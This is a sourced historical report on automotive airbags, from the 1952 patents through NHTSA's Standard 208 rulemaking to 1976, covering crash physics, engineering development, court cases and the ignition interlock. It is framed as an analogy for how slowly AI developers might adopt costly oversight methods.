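# Automotive airbags from the 1950s patents to the United States mandate, and what the delay implies for AI oversight

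## Seat belts, airbags and the 1966 safety law

An airbag is a cushion in a car's steering wheel or dashboard that inflates when a sensor detects the sudden deceleration of a crash, then deflates almost immediately. John W. Hetrick, an American inventor, filed the first patent application for an airbag in a car in August 1952. Federal law did not require airbags in all new American cars and light trucks until September 1998. *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208* (Kratzke, 1995) describes how the federal safety standard that eventually required airbags began in the late 1960s as a rule about seat belts.

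The delay is relevant to people who work on AI because they may face a similar one. An AI oversight method is a way for people, other AI systems or both to check what an AI system does or produces. Scalable oversight means methods that should keep working when the system is more capable than the people checking it. Such checks can cost money, take time or reduce performance, and a developer may resist them as car makers came to resist airbags. How long might it take developers to routinely use a useful method with such drawbacks, and what would shorten the delay?

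For lessons about AI oversight, the twenty-nine years from the first formal federal proposal, in 1969, to the last deadline, in 1998, are probably a better measure of the delay than the full forty-six. Engineering alone is least likely to explain that period. For roughly the first fifteen of the forty-six years, nobody had a bag that could inflate fast enough, and before 1966 no federal agency had the power to require one.

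*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) is a main source for this history. Martin Albaum was an officer of a car insurance company that supported airbag requirements. He also sat for eighteen years on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body that supported his study. He says he is not neutral. His interpretation of the car makers' motives calls for more care than his dates and documents, which are easy to rely on.

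### The collision inside the car

When a car hits a wall at 30 miles an hour, its front end crumples and the car stops within a couple of feet. An unbelted occupant keeps moving at close to the original speed until they hit the steering wheel, dashboard or windshield, which by then has stopped or nearly stopped. William Haddon and James Goddard, two public health physicians, called this the second collision in a 1962 paper (Albaum thinks they may have coined the term) and argued that it, rather than the crash itself, causes the injury.

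The harm a crash does to an occupant depends largely on the distance over which the body stops. At a constant deceleration *a*, a body moving at speed *v* stops in a distance *d*, where *a* = *v*²/2*d*. At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), stopping over 60 centimetres of crumpling car means a deceleration of about 15 times the force of gravity, while stopping over 5 centimetres of dented dashboard means about 180 times. A belt or an airbag lets the occupant slow down with the car, over something like the longer distance, and spreads the load across more of the body. The Montana Department of Transportation compares hitting a windshield at 40 miles an hour to hitting the ground after a fall from a five-story building.

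Little of this informed safety policy before the 1950s. Police, driving instructors and the National Safety Council, a private safety association, assumed that drivers cause accidents and that better driving would prevent them. People in medicine and aviation challenged that view. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know how, concluded in 1942 that the human body can briefly take up to 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across the body's long axis. Car and aircraft designers could therefore save many people by reducing and distributing the impact. His research group at Cornell helped the Indiana State Police collect crash data, and a 1952 report on the data linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown out of the car. Among those who stayed inside, most deaths came from striking doors, steering assemblies or windshields.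 The same year, DeHaven told automotive engineers that people were travelling loose inside cars, though nobody would ship anything fragile loose inside a container.

### Active and passive protection

Seat belts were the obvious remedy, and there was good evidence that they worked. Volvo studied 28,000 Swedish crashes and found that nobody wearing its combined lap and shoulder belts had died at speeds below 60 miles an hour, while unbelted occupants had died at speeds as low as 12. But only about a quarter of the drivers in those cars had been wearing the belts.

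American figures were worse, with estimates of lap-belt use in the late 1960s at about 15 to 20 percent. The federal safety agency reported in 1969 that a third of motorists with belts said they wore them, but that visual checks put the figure at a fifth. Council (1969), in *Seat Belts*, got a higher number by having researchers ride in a slow panel truck on North Carolina roads and look into the cars that overtook it. Of 868 drivers, 31.2 percent wore a belt. The share was 35.8 percent in cars from 1964 or later, when front lap belts had become standard equipment. But most of the observations came from main roads between towns, and the sample had a large share of out-of-state men, who wore belts more than other drivers did, so the higher number is compatible with the lower estimates. Even by Council's count, about two in three drivers with a belt available did not wear it.

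Public health workers distinguished between active and passive protection. Active protection, such as a manual belt, requires the person at risk to do something every time. Passive protection works without any action by that person. Examples in a car are an airbag and an automatic belt, which moves into place when the door closes. Goddard and Haddon wrote in 1962 that measures that do not need the public's continued cooperation had consistently proved more effective and should have priority.

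Haddon became the first head of the federal safety agency. At a Senate hearing in March 1967, Senator Norris Cotton asked him whether adding shoulder belts would make matters worse, since people already ignored lap belts. Haddon replied that he could not in good conscience leave out a device that worked. He said he would far prefer standards that required no action from the user, comparing them to pasteurizing milk and chlorinating water supplies, but conceded that restraint technology had not yet reached that point.

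The case for passive devices depends partly on how many people wear seat belts. Suppose a belt halves a wearer's risk of death and one driver in five wears it. If wearers and non-wearers crash equally often, belts reduce deaths by a tenth. A passive device fitted to every car would match that result if it cut the risk by only a tenth, one-fifth of the belt's effect on a wearer. At 90 percent belt use, the device would have to cut the risk by 45 percent.

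The argument for passive restraints depended heavily on the premise that most people would continue to leave their seat belts off. NHTSA surveys found that only about 11 percent of drivers wore belts as late as 1979, according to the National Academies. Official figures collected by the Marist Poll show that belt use then rose to 49 percent in 1990 and to 91.3 percent of adults in front seats in 2025. State belt laws and fines account for much of the early increase. Haddon's premise held for the first decade of the dispute but stopped being true well before the dispute ended, so the car makers' preferred alternative, getting people to wear belts, had more merit than it seemed to have in 1967.

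### What the 1966 Act demanded

Annual road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1960 to 53,000 in 1966. Senate hearings in 1965 drew public attention to road safety, as did *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book by the young lawyer Ralph Nader that attacked the industry's designs. General Motors then hired private detectives to investigate Nader and had to admit it before a Senate subcommittee, which weakened the industry's case against federal regulation. According to a legislative summary at the University of Delaware, the Senate passed its bill by 76 votes to none and the House by 371 to none. President Johnson signed the legislation on September 9, 1966.

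The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* directed the Secretary of Commerce, and soon afterwards the Secretary of Transportation, to issue safety standards for new vehicles. Its definition of "motor vehicle safety" covers the second collision, because it includes protection against unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents happen, as well as against unreasonable risk of accidents. Each standard had to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and use objective terms. It had to take effect between 180 days and one year after the Secretary issued it, unless the Secretary found good cause for another date. A rule that required a device still under development would need that exception.

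The most important word for airbags in the 1966 law was "practicable", which Congress did not define precisely. The House committee wanted the Secretary to weigh all relevant factors, including technological ability and economics. The Senate committee wrote that safety should be the overriding consideration, but also expected attention to reasonable cost, feasibility and lead time. Both sides of the later dispute could find support in the committees' positions.

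Scholars disagree about whether the Act was meant to force new technology. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, describe a law with technology-forcing aims, meaning that it empowered the agency to set requirements that existing products did not meet and so make the industry develop ones that did. Albaum finds no clear encouragement of technology-forcing in the legislative record and no stated preference for passive devices, although the law's supporters held both ideas. The Act's text partly supports Mashaw and Harfst. It told the Secretary to base the first standards, due by January 31, 1967, on existing ones, and to issue "new and revised" standards a year later, which suggests that Congress expected the second set to go further. But the Act allowed the agency to go further without instructing it to, so an agency that tried to force a technology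 would have to defend the attempt mostly on its own reasoning.

Congress also limited the form a rule could take. The Act called for performance standards, which set a result that the vehicle must achieve in a test and let the manufacturer choose the device, rather than design standards, which specify the device. For crash protection, a performance standard might cap the forces on a dummy when the car hits a barrier at a given speed. Car makers had favoured performance standards since at least 1959 because they left engineers free to compete. Yet the agency's first rule on occupant protection was a design standard that required lap and shoulder belts in the outer front seats and lap belts elsewhere. The agency admitted this in 1967 and explained that researchers did not yet know enough about the forces on the body to write the rule in general terms.

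This preference greatly affected airbags, because an agency confined to performance standards could not straightforwardly order car makers to install them. It could set a test that an airbag would pass, but a manufacturer could pass the same test with a cheaper automatic belt. Congress named the device itself only in 1991, in a provision (now on GovInfo, the government's document service) that calls for an "inflatable restraint".

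Anyone adversely affected by a standard could challenge it in a federal court of appeals within sixty days of its issue, usually before it took effect. Car makers could therefore contest a rule before building any cars to meet it. Mashaw and Harfst put much of the blame on this early review for the agency's retreat, by the mid-1980s, from writing standards to recalling defective cars. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether rulemaking has slowed across the federal government. The Act also allowed the same kind of challenge to an order revoking a standard, and insurers used that provision in 1981.

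The fine was $1,000 per violation, capped at $400,000 for a related series, which was trivial for General Motors, whose profit in 1964 was $1.7 billion. The stronger sanction was a court order to stop the sale of cars that did not comply. The Act barred states from setting different standards on any point that a federal standard covered. It also provided that meeting a federal standard did not exempt a company from common-law liability, so people hurt in a car could still argue that its maker should have done more than the minimum.

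### The parties and the main dates

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has carried out the Act since 1970, and this report also uses that name for its predecessors. Its rule on protecting occupants in a crash is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 (Standard 208). General Motors, Ford and Chrysler dominated the American car industry. General Motors and Ford did early work on airbags but later opposed rules that would require passive restraints. Parts suppliers had more to gain from a new device, and the supplier Eaton, Yale and Towne demonstrated an airbag to NHTSA in 1968. Car insurers had mostly avoided quarrels with the manufacturers, but they came to see safety rules as a way to slow the rise in premiums.

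By 1983 Standard 208 had been through about sixty rulemaking notices, on the count that Supreme Court Justice White (1983) gave in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*. His opinion is also the source for most of the dates between 1967 and 1983 in this outline:

- **1952:** Hetrick files his patent application.
- **1966:** Congress passes the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act.
- **1967:** NHTSA issues Standard 208 as a seat-belt rule.
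- **1969:** The Department of Transportation formally proposes to require passive restraints.
- **1976–77:** One Secretary of Transportation suspends the passive restraint requirement, and his successor issues a new one within months of taking office.
- **1981:** NHTSA rescinds that requirement before it takes effect.
- **1983:** The Supreme Court rules that NHTSA failed to justify the rescission.
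- **1984:** The Department of Transportation restores the requirement in a compromise rule, with a clause that would cancel it if enough states passed seat-belt laws.
- **1991:** Congress orders airbags by name.
- **1998:** From September, every new car and light truck must have them.

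## From a 1952 patent application to a device that worked

John Hetrick thought of the airbag after swerving into a ditch to avoid a rock on a Sunday drive in the spring of 1952. He and his wife both threw up their hands to keep their seven-year-old daughter off the dashboard, he recalled in *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, a history of the engineering in the magazine Invention & Technology. He also remembered repairing a Navy torpedo in 1944, when escaping compressed air filled its canvas cover and shot the cover to the ceiling. He applied for a patent in August 1952 and received it a year later. His wife wrote to the car companies in Detroit. Some sent forms, which the couple filled in and returned, but they heard nothing more.

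Hetrick was first in the United States, but Walter Linderer, an inventor in Munich, had applied for a German patent on a similar device ten months earlier, in October 1951.

### What the two men patented

Hetrick's device was entirely mechanical. His patent, *Safety cushion assembly for automotive vehicles*, describes a weight on rollers inside a cylinder, with a spring holding it in place. If the car slowed suddenly, the weight would keep moving, overcome the spring and drag a valve open. Air would flow from a tank through a branching pipe to cushions on the steering wheel, glove compartment and instrument panel. Hetrick wanted a cheap accessory that would fit any make of car. Owners could fill the tank from an ordinary service-station pump and reset the system with knobs on the dashboard.

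*Einrichtung zum Schutze von in Fahrzeugen befindlichen Personen gegen Verletzungen bei Zusammenstößen* (Deutsches Patent- und Markenamt, 2010) reproduces Linderer's drawing of an electrical trigger. When something hits the bumper, a contact closes and opens the valve on a tank of compressed air. The driver could also set off the airbag, according to *Automotive Archaeology* (The Truth About Cars).

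Neither design would have filled a bag in time. A driver cannot react to a crash within a few hundredths of a second, and air at service-station pressure moves too slowly through a valve and pipe. Hetrick also meant his cushions to inflate under hard braking, when a driver most needs to see the road. Braking slows a car at less than 1 g (the acceleration of gravity), while a serious crash slows it at 15 g or more, so a usable sensor would have to trigger almost instantly in a crash but not under braking.

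### How an airbag works, in milliseconds

The car in the earlier example, which crumples by 60 centimetres when it hits a wall at 30 miles an hour, stops after about 90 milliseconds. An unbelted driver slides forward relative to the car by ½*at*², where *a* is the car's deceleration (about 15 g) and *t* is the time since impact. The driver has moved 3 centimetres after 20 milliseconds, 12 after 40 and 60 after 90. Real cars do not slow at a constant rate, but these figures are close to those in Invention & Technology, where occupants are leaving their seats at 40 milliseconds and hit the interior at about 90.

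Albaum instead says the occupant hits the interior after 40 milliseconds. That looks too short for this crash, but 40 milliseconds is still a sensible deadline for the bag, because a full bag takes up much of the space the driver is moving into, and a bag that is still expanding when the driver reaches it strikes the driver instead of cushioning them.

A deployment starts with a sensor near the front of the car, which closes an electrical circuit. The Eaton and Ford engineers who described their design in January 1968 wanted this signal within 20 milliseconds of the impact. One account of the design, Kemmerer, Chute and Hass (1968), in *Automatic Inflatable Occupant Restraint System*, gave 40 milliseconds as the target for actuating the cushion. In a typical driver's airbag of the 1990s, the current fires a small charge that lights a solid propellant, which burns to produce nitrogen. The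 gas passes through a filter that cools it, and it fills a bag of 2.3 cubic feet in 30 milliseconds. (That leaves the sensor only about 10 if the bag is to be full at 40.)

The driver's body pushes the nitrogen out through vents over the next 45 milliseconds. Without vents, the bag would act like a spring and throw the driver back into the seat.

A driver who stops from 30 miles an hour over 0.1 metres undergoes about 92 g. If the bag and the crumpling car together provide 0.4 metres, this falls to about 23 g. The bag also spreads the load. In May 1969 NHTSA estimated that a 200-pound man would suffer minor to moderate injuries at 40 g in lap and shoulder belts and at 80 g with an airbag, though it had little test data.

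### Ford and General Motors lose interest

Ford was working on airbags by 1957, but according to Albaum it apparently got no further than identifying the main problems, which were the trigger and a gas that could fill the bag in 40 milliseconds. Its researchers timed how fast rubber life rafts inflated, and the results supported colleagues who thought 40 milliseconds was impossible. Some people at Ford had also hoped that the "Lifeguard" package on its 1956 cars, which included seat belts, a padded dashboard and a dished steering wheel, would sell so well that nobody would need anything as complicated as an airbag. Ford's sales fell, executives blamed the safety campaign, and airbag research lost its priority. General Motors also did some airbag work in the late 1950s or 1960, enough to learn how large the job was.

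Chrysler had a chance to develop an airbag even earlier. In 1955, David Peter Hass, a student at the company's engineering institute, wrote his master's thesis on a gas-filled airbag. Chrysler was not interested and put him to work on automatic transmissions.

Aviation research kept the idea going. Carl Clark, at the aircraft company Martin, studied airbags for spacecraft and airliners under a NASA contract. Clark, Blechschmidt and Gordon (1964), in *Impact Protection With the “Airstop” Restraint System*, described drop tests and the crash of a DC-7 airliner, and reported that their system passed a third or less of the vehicle's load on to the occupant. But they inflated the bags beforehand, which avoided the hardest problems. For cars, they suggested bags triggered by the driver, by abrupt braking or by bumper contact, much as Hetrick and Linderer had more than a decade before. Clark and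 Blechschmidt (1965), in *Human Transportation Fatalities and Protection Against Rear and Side Crash Loads*, proposed transparent chest bags that would inflate automatically as a crash developed. Clark told a House committee in 1966 that engineers still had to work out how to inflate and deflate a bag quickly.

### Eaton finds the missing parts

Serious development of airbags for cars began in about 1964 at Eaton, Yale and Towne, which was looking for new products. It recruited Hass, nine years after his thesis. William Carey, the executive behind the project, had sold it to the company as a way to protect children on school buses, and started with a budget of $100,000. The Truth About Cars describes a team that studied popcorn and party balloons and experimented with blasting caps, which blew one bag apart. The programme eventually employed 100 people and spent $35 million of Eaton's money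 and another $100 million from car makers.

The gas supply improved first. In 1966 the US Army's White Sands proving ground produced a valve that a small explosive charge could open, and Ford resumed its research and began working with Eaton. Their design stored nitrogen at 3,500 pounds per square inch. A detonator about as powerful as a .22 rifle cartridge released the gas into a nylon passenger bag of nine to ten cubic feet, inflating it to a final pressure of about 2 pounds per square inch. Ignoring losses and cooling, a bottle of about 1.3 litres would hold enough gas at the storage pressure to fill the bag.

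Stored gas was still heavy and bulky, so chemists tried solid propellants. The rocket-motor maker Thiokol began experiments in 1968. The same year, John Pietz, a chemist at Talley Defense Systems, started work on sodium azide after General Motors asked the company for something faster than compressed air. Sodium azide gives off harmless nitrogen but is toxic if swallowed, and Pietz had trouble persuading car makers to accept it. Olin, another supplier, had a powder-driven prototype by September 1969. It filled one cubic foot in 40 to 50 milliseconds, according to Commercial Motor's *Safety cushion inflation system* (1969). That is about a tenth of the Eaton bag's volume, and inflation alone took all the time allowed, leaving none for the sensor.

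Allen Breed, a New Jersey engineer, solved the sensor problem with a mechanism from military fuzes. A magnet holds a steel ball at one end of a tube. In a crash the ball breaks free and slides along the tube until it closes an electrical contact. Air in the tube slows the ball enough that potholes do not set off the bag. The sensor cost five dollars. Invention & Technology dates it to 1969 and The Truth About Cars to around 1967. Breed also patented a bag made of two layers of fabric, folded so that gas could escape as the occupant pressed into it. Although the sensor was cheap and reliable, his company won a contract with Ford only in the early 1980s, after a decade of development and marketing, according to MIT Alumni Association's *Meet the MIT Alumnus Who Helped Make Airbags a Reality*.

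### Sled tests and baboons

In a January 1968 paper, Eaton and Ford engineers reported 42 sled tests and one barrier crash. Compared with lap belts alone, the airbag system reduced the load on the belts by 50 to 70 percent and head and chest deceleration by 40 to 50 percent. The engineers wrote that the tests showed levels of survivability "unapproached by any other known restraint system". They kept the lap belt in their design because a deflated bag gives no protection in a second impact. An Eaton spokesman told *The New York Times* that the system could be ready in three or four years, while a Ford spokesman thought ten more likely. General Motors first sold airbag cars to the public in the 1974 model year, roughly midway between the two estimates.

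*Experimental Impact Protection with Advanced Automotive Restraint Systems* (Snyder, Young and Snow, 1967) reports nine airbag tests with baboons on a sled at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, at speeds of 48 to 64 miles an hour and peak decelerations of 33 to 57 g. Animals survived at 57 g. Kemmerer and colleagues compared this with fatal injuries at 40 g in the best of the other systems tested. Later accounts disagree about which system that was. Albaum names an experimental shoulder harness, while Invention & Technology names conventional seat belts.

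According to the original paper, Snyder and colleagues folded each baboon's airbag, scaled down to a third of full size, into a test instrument panel, and it deployed fully in 20 milliseconds. So by mid-1967 a small bag could open fast enough. Albaum also describes the bags as pre-inflated, which contradicts the paper and would make the result much less useful.

But the set-up favoured the airbag in other ways. An electronic pulse fired the bag as the sled entered the brake, so the experiment did not test a crash sensor. The baboons were under anaesthetic and wore lap belts, and a loop of rope held each one upright until 0.6 seconds before impact. These tests are good evidence that an airbag helps an occupant who wears a lap belt and sits where the designers expect, but they provide little evidence about someone who is unbelted or leaning forward when the bag goes off.

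### Technical limits or lack of effort?

Ralph Nader wrote in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that General Motors and Ford had worked on an airbag in about 1958, dropped the inquiry, and then refused to communicate with outside scientists interested in it.

The engineers' account puts more weight on the difficulty of the task. Invention & Technology adds that strict antitrust law stopped car makers from cooperating on airbags, so they had to duplicate each other's work. That is a fair point about Ford and General Motors, but it would not obviously have stopped either company from talking to a university researcher or to Clark. The magazine also credits General Motors with diligent work through the 1960s, but Albaum mentions none between 1960 and 1968. According to both sources, Ford stopped for years.

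Eaton took about four years to get from a serious start to a convincing demonstration. If Ford had made the same effort in 1957 and found its own way to release gas quickly, it might have reached that stage in about 1961, six or seven years sooner. If fast inflation had to wait for the Army's 1966 valve, more effort would have saved almost no time.

The loss was probably several years. Solid rocket propellants and military fuzes, which later supplied the gas source and sensor, already existed in the 1950s, and the car makers do not seem to have tried hard to adapt them. Hass's nine years away from airbags also suggest that time was lost. But Ford's engineers faced a real obstacle when they stopped.

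### What remained unsolved in 1968 and 1969

On July 19, 1968, at Eaton's request, William Haddon of NHTSA met the supplier and the four largest American car makers to discuss four questions about people rather than machinery:

1. Would the noise of the bag damage hearing?
2. How hard would the bag hit an occupant who was out of position?
3. Would tests with human volunteers match the results from dummies?
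4. How would drivers react if a bag went off by accident?

Haddon called airbags extremely promising but warned against forcing any approach into use before engineers had fully evaluated it. He offered no agency money for the work. Joan Claybrook, then his assistant, recalled that he considered development the industry's job and evaluation the agency's.

Thirteen months later, at a public meeting on August 27 and 28, 1969, NHTSA's Robert Carter presented most of these questions as settled. In about 40 sled tests with human volunteers, the worst injury had been a bloody nose. No bag had gone off by accident in road tests, and drivers had kept control when researchers fired one at the wrong moment.

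People at the 1968 meeting had worried most about noise, and tests in a small car had measured 160 decibels, louder than a shotgun blast. Carter said that 91 people had sat through a deployment without pain or eardrum damage. But an undamaged eardrum does not rule out temporary hearing loss. In 1970 a German motoring magazine, quoted in Zwischengas' *Von den Anfängen des Airbag* (2012), reported that about two-thirds of the subjects in Eaton's tests recovered within 24 hours, and all but 5 percent of the rest within a week. These may not have been the same volunteers, but Carter's statement could be accurate and still leave out something that mattered.

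Others at the meeting were more cautious. Lawrence Patrick, a crash researcher at Wayne State University, had tested a steering-wheel airbag with the cadaver of a 76-year-old man and found fractures, though not life-threatening ones. He thought airbags were not ready for cars but would be within a few years. Ford's chief body engineer, Stuart Frey, tried to demonstrate an airbag outside the hall, but nothing happened when he pressed the button. The national press covered the failure. According to The Truth About Cars, Henry Ford II was so angry that he temporarily cancelled the programme.

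General Motors gave the most serious warning. In its tests, a small unbelted female dummy slid completely under the bag. A dummy of a six-year-old child was resting against the instrument panel, too close to the bag, which threw it back with lethal force when it inflated. General Motors still told the meeting that a fully passive system offered the greatest promise for protecting occupants and that it was speeding up its own work.

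That summer and autumn, Ford also found that the bag could kill a child standing with their face near it. The bag opened too late in angled crashes, and its deployment bent the instrument panel and broke the windshield. Frey told an international conference in May 1970 that a redesigned bag seemed to remove the danger to a standing child but bent the panel more. By then Ford had worked only on the right front passenger's seat in a standard-size car, and had assumed that the passenger would wear a lap belt.

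These were engineering problems, and the companies had test results showing them. The Department of Transportation had nevertheless proposed in the summer of 1969 to require passive restraints by January 1972, on the grounds that the airbag was in its final stages of development. The airbag was not that far along for the standard the department had in mind. Carey, the Eaton executive, defended the airbag in the mid-1990s, after deployments had killed dozens of children and small women. He said that his team's earliest research had shown the risk to unbelted and out-of-position children, and that Eaton had not hidden it from car makers or regulators.

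## Eleven years of federal rulemaking, 1969 to 1980

Between 1969 and 1980 the Department of Transportation proposed or set eight starting dates for passive restraints, but no car maker had to install the restraints under any of them. Manufacturers needed time to design the equipment and build the tools to make it, so most of the dates were roughly two and a half to four years away. That gave the car makers, a court, a president, Congress or a new Secretary of Transportation (five people held that post in those years) enough time to get the date changed.

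### The first rules, 1969 to 1972

The first of the five, John Volpe, was sceptical about airbags. NHTSA's staff arranged for an advisory council to request a presentation at a meeting he would attend, and Albaum reports that the test films won him over. On June 26, 1969, Volpe approved the first notice, which set a target date of January 1, 1972. Its title, "Inflatable Occupant Restraint Systems", was odd because the law called for performance standards, not a particular technology, though the text also allowed other passive systems that gave comparable protection. It was an advance notice, which an agency uses to collect comments before it drafts a rule, and was not binding. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz said they could not meet the date, and the other manufacturers asked for more time.

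Douglas Toms, the new head of NHTSA, issued a detailed proposal in May 1970. He postponed the deadline for cars by a year, to January 1, 1973, but demanded protection that required no action by the occupant, in every seat and in frontal, side and rollover crashes. Nobody had an established way to pass the side-crash test. The notice nevertheless called any delay beyond the earliest practicable date "unconscionable".

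In mid-1970 the car makers were arguing mainly about timing. In June, General Motors proposed to put airbags in 150,000 cars in the 1973 model year, have capacity for a million in the next, and make airbags standard in all its cars and light trucks by the autumn of 1974. Chrysler said it could comply by 1975. Adopting General Motors' schedule would have delayed NHTSA's deadline by less than two years, and the largest manufacturer would have found it hard to call the date impossible. The schedule may have been optimistic, though, because six weeks earlier General Motors had called for open-ended testing, and it never explained what had changed. It also wanted NHTSA to drop the rollover test.

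The final rule of November 1970 gave manufacturers six more months for front seats, until July 1, 1973, and eighteen more for rear seats. It also stopped requiring seat belts in cars with passive protection. NHTSA argued that few people wore belts and that belts could make airbags less effective in some high-speed crashes, but it did not document the second claim. Every car maker asked for changes. In March 1971 NHTSA reissued the rule. It moved the front-seat deadline to August 15, 1973, to fit the start of a model year, and set a deadline two years later for protecting every seat in every kind of crash.

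Ford's executives met President Nixon the following month, and the White House then told Volpe to delay the requirement. His department negotiated a new version with the manufacturers, and NHTSA proposed it in October 1971 and adopted it in February 1972. The new version postponed mandatory passive restraints to August 15, 1975. For the two model years before that, manufacturers could instead install an ignition interlock, which stops a car from starting until the people in the front seats have fastened their belts. NHTSA cited no research on whether interlocks would work, because none existed.

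### The court case about a dummy

Chrysler, Ford and American Motors had already gone to court in the spring of 1971. Jeep and an association of car importers joined them, and the result, on December 5, 1972, was the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). (The Sixth Circuit is the federal appeals court whose territory includes Detroit.)

All three judges rejected the car makers' broadest argument, that NHTSA could not require technology the industry had yet to develop. They held that the 1966 Act allowed the agency to force the development of new technology and did not confine it to "devices already fully developed". They also accepted that engineers had either solved the problems with noise, sensors and out-of-position occupants or were working on them. In their view, NHTSA could choose passive restraints over belts that people had to fasten.

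The rule failed because its test dummy did not meet the 1966 Act's requirement that standards be objective. NHTSA had defined the dummy by citing a Society of Automotive Engineers recommended practice that gave no specific criteria for building the head and allowed a neck that did not bend enough. Two dummies could fit this description and give different readings in identical crashes, so the same car could pass the manufacturer's test and fail the government's. In a two-to-one decision, the judges sent the rule back to NHTSA to fix this and told the agency to make sure the standard did not drive convertibles and sports cars off the market.

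Judge William Miller dissented on the test dummy in *Chrysler Corp v Department of Transportation*, arguing that if NHTSA could make the industry develop a new safety device, it could also make the industry develop the means of testing it. He thought an objective standard only had to be measurable. His view fits well with the rest of the ruling, but it leaves a practical problem, since a company that could be banned from selling its cars needs to know in advance what counts as a pass.

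Commenters warned NHTSA in 1970 that the dummy specification was incomplete, and the agency replied that no better one was available. In October 1971 it admitted the gaps and promised not to penalise manufacturers for variation that those gaps caused. After the ruling, NHTSA chose not to appeal. It told Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had become its main focus, and in August 1973 it adopted the Hybrid II, which General Motors had developed with a specialist laboratory.

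That repair took eight months, a small part of the eleven years, but the ruling did more damage through what happened during those months. Nixon replaced Volpe after the 1972 election and Toms left in March 1973, so the rule lost the two officials who had pushed hardest for it. General Motors said the new dummy had come too late for its 1974 models. It cut its planned number of airbag cars from 100,000 to 50,000 for that model year, and from a million to 100,000 for the next.

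Ford won a second case in February 1973, when the Sixth Circuit applied its *Chrysler* ruling to the 1972 version of the standard. The interlock option survived, but NHTSA could no longer use the rejected dummy to test the belts that went with it, and the agency dropped the injury limits for those belts. A manufacturer could now comply by installing lap and shoulder belts with an interlock, without having to meet injury limits in dummy tests.

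### The ignition interlock

Most car makers chose the interlock for their 1974 models. It worked with belts they already knew how to make, while only General Motors was close to selling airbags in any number. It was also cheaper. NHTSA later assumed a price of $100 a car for belts with an interlock and $210 for airbags with lap belts.

General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat nevertheless asked NHTSA to drop the interlock because unreliable ones would annoy customers. Even Ford, which had promoted the idea, worried about the public's reaction. NHTSA called these concerns speculative and said that quality control was the manufacturers' job.

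The manufacturers were right. By October 19, 1973, early in the model year, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that over 98 percent of them opposed it. People called it cumbersome and an infringement of their rights. Some interlocks malfunctioned and left drivers stranded. Many owners disabled theirs, often with a mechanic's help.

But the interlock did get more people to wear belts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that 44 percent of city drivers in interlock cars wore both lap and shoulder belts and another 9 percent wore only the lap belt. In cars with the earlier buzzer and warning light, 8 percent wore both and 19 percent wore only the lap belt. Total belt use had roughly doubled, and use of both belts had risen more than fivefold. The buzzer and light had made almost no difference, with belt use at 18 percent in cars that had them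 and 16 percent in cars that did not. NHTSA expected the interlock's effect to shrink as more owners learned to disconnect it, but no other device had raised belt use nearly as much. Its drawback was that it bothered drivers on every trip, even though it helped only in a crash.

In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 for an amendment by Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire Republican, that would have banned the interlock and guaranteed buyers the option of seat belts instead of passive restraints from the 1977 model year. That option would have ruled out a passive restraint requirement. Wyman objected to making every buyer pay an extra $200 to $300, the car makers' estimate for airbags. Claude Brinegar, Volpe's successor, opposed the seat belt option, and safety groups and insurers lobbied against it.

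Congress settled on a compromise, which President Ford signed on October 28, 1974. NHTSA had 120 days to end the requirements for interlocks and continuous buzzers. It could still require restraints other than seat belts, but only after public hearings, and it had to send any such rule to Congress. According to the history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the two houses then had sixty days to veto the rule by a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. Airbags faced this new political obstacle largely because of the interlock, which their supporters had accepted as a stopgap.

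The ban also made automatic belts less effective. In April 1974 NHTSA had required them to have an emergency release, and relied on an interlock and buzzer to make people reattach the belt. Congress prohibited the interlock and the continuous buzzer but left the release requirement in place. An owner could now unbuckle an automatic belt once and leave it off permanently, which became a central issue when NHTSA withdrew the standard in 1981.

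### Coleman's demonstration plan

James Gregory, who succeeded Toms, had proposed a more modest standard in March 1974. It would have required passive protection only in the front seats, from the 1977 model year. NHTSA had concluded that passive protection in the rear was not worth its cost, and it would now allow belts for rollovers. All four major American manufacturers opposed even this version.

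NHTSA backed the proposal with its first major cost-benefit analysis of an occupant protection rule. In revisions made in December 1974, the agency estimated that airbags with lap belts would prevent 11,600 deaths a year once every car had them, compared with 2,700 for lap and shoulder belts. It estimated benefits at 3.2 times costs for airbags and 1.8 times for belts. These figures assumed that belt use would fall to 20 percent without the interlock, so critics could reasonably argue that belt laws might save as many people for less money. An Australian law had already raised belt use to 75 percent in metropolitan Victoria, including Melbourne. But no American state had passed a belt law, and Congress had just withdrawn the grants meant to encourage them to do so.

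After Gregory held a five-day public meeting in May 1975, NHTSA extended the existing options by a year, to August 31, 1976, instead of issuing a new rule. When Gregory resigned early in 1976, he recommended requiring passive restraints for drivers by the 1980 model year and for front passengers two years later. He called the small amount of field data the proposal's "Achilles heel" but thought NHTSA knew enough to proceed.

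William Coleman, who had become Secretary in 1975, took charge of the decision himself. In June 1976 the Department of Transportation (1976) announced a hearing for August and proposed another one-year extension, to August 31, 1977, which NHTSA adopted. Coleman announced his conclusion on December 6, a month after President Ford lost the election. He found that airbags worked and could cost about $100 a car, and that a rule including airbags or other passive restraints could prevent 12,000 deaths a year. He nevertheless suspended the requirement because he believed most Americans would not accept airbags. His department estimated that if the public rebelled and Congress then overturned the rule, the industry would lose $600 million and people would trust safety regulation less.

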